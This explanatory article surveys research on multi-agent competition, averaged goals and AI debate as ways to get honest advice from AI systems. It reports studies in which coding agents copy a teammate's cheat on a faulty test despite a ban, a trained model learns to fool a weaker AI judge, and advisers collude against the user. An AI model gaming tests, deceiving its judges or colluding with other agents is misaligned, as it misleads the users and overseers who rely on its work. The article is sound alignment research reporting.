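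| Tries out every agent, then uses only the best one | None | At most 2ε worse than a perfectly aligned agent |

The guarantee for the user who sometimes picks a worse action is of little practical use. Its error terms shrink so slowly that, even with only two actions, it guarantees nothing until the conversation has lasted more than a quadrillion rounds. This is a worst case, and the results of real conversations may be much better.

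Trying out every agent and then using one is closer to how organizations buy software. But the trial has to measure accurately how well the user would do with each agent, and it would fail to do so if an agent gave good advice only during the trial.

For competition to help, the agents also have to respond to each other. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defender whose utilities add up to the judge's, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. Each adviser plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defender identifies every innocent defendant but describes half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge is right two thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone.

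### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether such a mix exists for language models. They had a model rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and treated its ratings as the user's utility. They then gave the same model 100 rephrased versions of the prompt to imitate imperfect attempts to copy the user. The best weighted mix of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version. For films in the MovieLens dataset, where the target was the average human rating, the error was about 71% lower. On OpinionQA, a set of American opinion-survey questions, mixes of nine language models also came closer to individual people's answers than any single model did.

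These tests check a weaker condition than the theorems require. The theorems depend on the largest error for any action, which can be large even when the average error is small. The ETHICS test also used the same model as both the "user" and the "agents", so it could not detect mistakes that the model makes under every prompt.

The paper also includes calculations for small games with up to six agents. In one set of calculations, each agent starts with the advice that suits it best. Agents that the user hasn't chosen then offer better advice whenever they would gain by winning the user over. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often much better. In most cases, adding a second agent brought a large improvement. The calculations support the mathematics, but they don't show that trained language models would compete this way.

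### Averaging the goals inside one agent

If a weighted mix of several goals is within ε of the user's goal for every action, one agent can maximize that mix. The mix's value is at most ε too low for the best action and at most ε too high for the agent's choice, so the user again loses at most 2ε. One agent therefore gives the user the same guarantee as competition, provided the designer knows the weights.

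Equal weights can fail badly. Suppose adviser B's bias is three times as large, so that it gains or loses 0.9 instead of 0.3. Weights of ¾ and ¼ still cancel the biases, and competition still leads to honest advice even if no one knows those weights. But a single agent that weights the two advisers' goals equally would prescribe drug B to everyone, and the doctor's average would fall to 0.46. In the MovieLens test, too, the plain average did worse than the best single version.

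Equal weights work if the agents' errors are independent and average to zero. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many agents this takes. With 10 actions and 10 states, 415 agents are enough for a 95% chance that the plain average of their utilities is within 0.1 of the user's utility for every action and state. A single agent could then use that average.

A designer can also estimate the weights from a sample of the user's ratings, as in the ETHICS and MovieLens tests. Competition has a clearer advantage when different companies own the agents and keep their goals private, because the user then only has to compare results.

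### Shared errors, missing goals and collusion

Neither design corrects an error that all the goals share. Suppose both drug companies also profit from scans. A scan for a patient who doesn't need one lowers the doctor's score by 0.1 but raises each adviser's score by 0.1. Neither adviser gains by telling the doctor that the scan is unnecessary, and a single agent that averages the advisers' goals would order it too.

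A goal that no agent has is lost in the same way. Suppose the delivery fleet's operator also wants quiet streets, but its agents care only about speed and energy. If two timetables are equally fast and use the same amount of energy, the agents are indifferent between them, even if only one sends vans past homes at night. Any weighted mix of the agents' scores is also the same for both timetables.

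Competition also fails if the agents can make deals. The theorems exclude deals because they consider only changes that one agent makes alone. When adviser B has the larger bias, giving drug B instead of drug A to a patient who needs drug A is worth 1.4 more to adviser B and 1.0 less to adviser A. If adviser B pays adviser A 1.2 to recommend drug B as well, the deal leaves each of them 0.2 better off. The two advisers then in effect maximize the sum of their goals, as the single agent with equal weights does, and the doctor again averages 0.46.

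Agents that started with different errors can also come to share the same error by copying each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade cheating to pass it. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

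Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings worked better when they came early. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, one planted cheater raised cheating to 30% after a few rounds, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Once a cheat had been accepted into the record, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

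The model matters as well. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid's agents all had the same task, and none gained by exposing a teammate. Rival agents might report a cheat instead of copying it, but the experiments didn't test this. A designer who relies on agents making different errors still has good reason to limit how much they see of each other's work.

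The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the behavior spread.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each tries only to convince a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, in the hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. The agents' goals conflict by design, so the user doesn't have to rely on their biases cancelling out.

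Part of the motivation came from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if a debate can run long enough and both sides argue perfectly, a limited judge can in principle settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

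Most tests compare debate with a single adviser assigned to argue for an answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate with the single adviser than with debate. The adviser caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring relevant evidence.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. In the single-adviser condition, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. At those rates, a single adviser would beat debate if it argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time. Debate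 is therefore most useful when there is a serious risk that the adviser is wrong or dishonest.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar gain for people judging scientific topics they knew little about. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but didn't improve with a single adviser. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, although chance could explain that fall.

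*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In tests on code and logic problems, an AI critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

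An opponent can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems, using rewards from a weaker AI judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed close to its peak as training continued. Rewarding the model directly for correct answers, which requires already having the answers, gave 77.3%. Even when prompts pushed the model toward misaligned behavior, training raised its accuracy with or without the critic, and the model did better with the critic.

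In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this also made complicated objections harder to explain.

### AI judges and skilled advocates

A debate can produce the wrong result if the judge rewards the better advocate rather than the better case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (first released in April 2026) measures this risk for language models acting as legal judges. It uses 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of various language models gave rulings.

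Because the experimenters assigned sides at random, each advocate would have won about half the time if skill made no difference. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of cases, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91%.

Some of this influence may be legitimate, because a stronger advocate may raise better points. Yet giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case barely reduced the differences between them. It is also hard to say which arguments were better, since two law graduates who compared 180 pairs agreed on only 100. Neither graduate ranked GPT-4o's arguments last, although the AI judges consistently found them the least persuasive.

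A judge that skilled advocates find hard to sway isn't necessarily a good one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, a small model, responded less to the advocates' skill than almost any other judge. But reversing the order of the arguments changed 58% of its rulings, so it was probably close to guessing. The same reversal changed 11% to 18% of rulings by the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

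Weaker judges were especially easy to sway when they heard only one side. Qwen3-32B reversed its earlier ruling 93% of the time after seeing a single argument against it, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second advocate is therefore most useful to weaker judges, even though they are the worst at weighing the two arguments.

Adding AI judges may help only if they differ from one another. In the October 2026 debate study, discussion among seven judges built on a mix of models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussion among seven copies of one model lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1%, and copies in the minority gave up correct views more often than they corrected wrong ones.

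For the delivery fleet, a designer could build both advocates from the same model and have the dispatcher hear each case twice, with the order reversed. This would reduce the effects of the advocates' relative skill and speaking order, but one position might still be easier to argue convincingly, whether or not it was the better choice.
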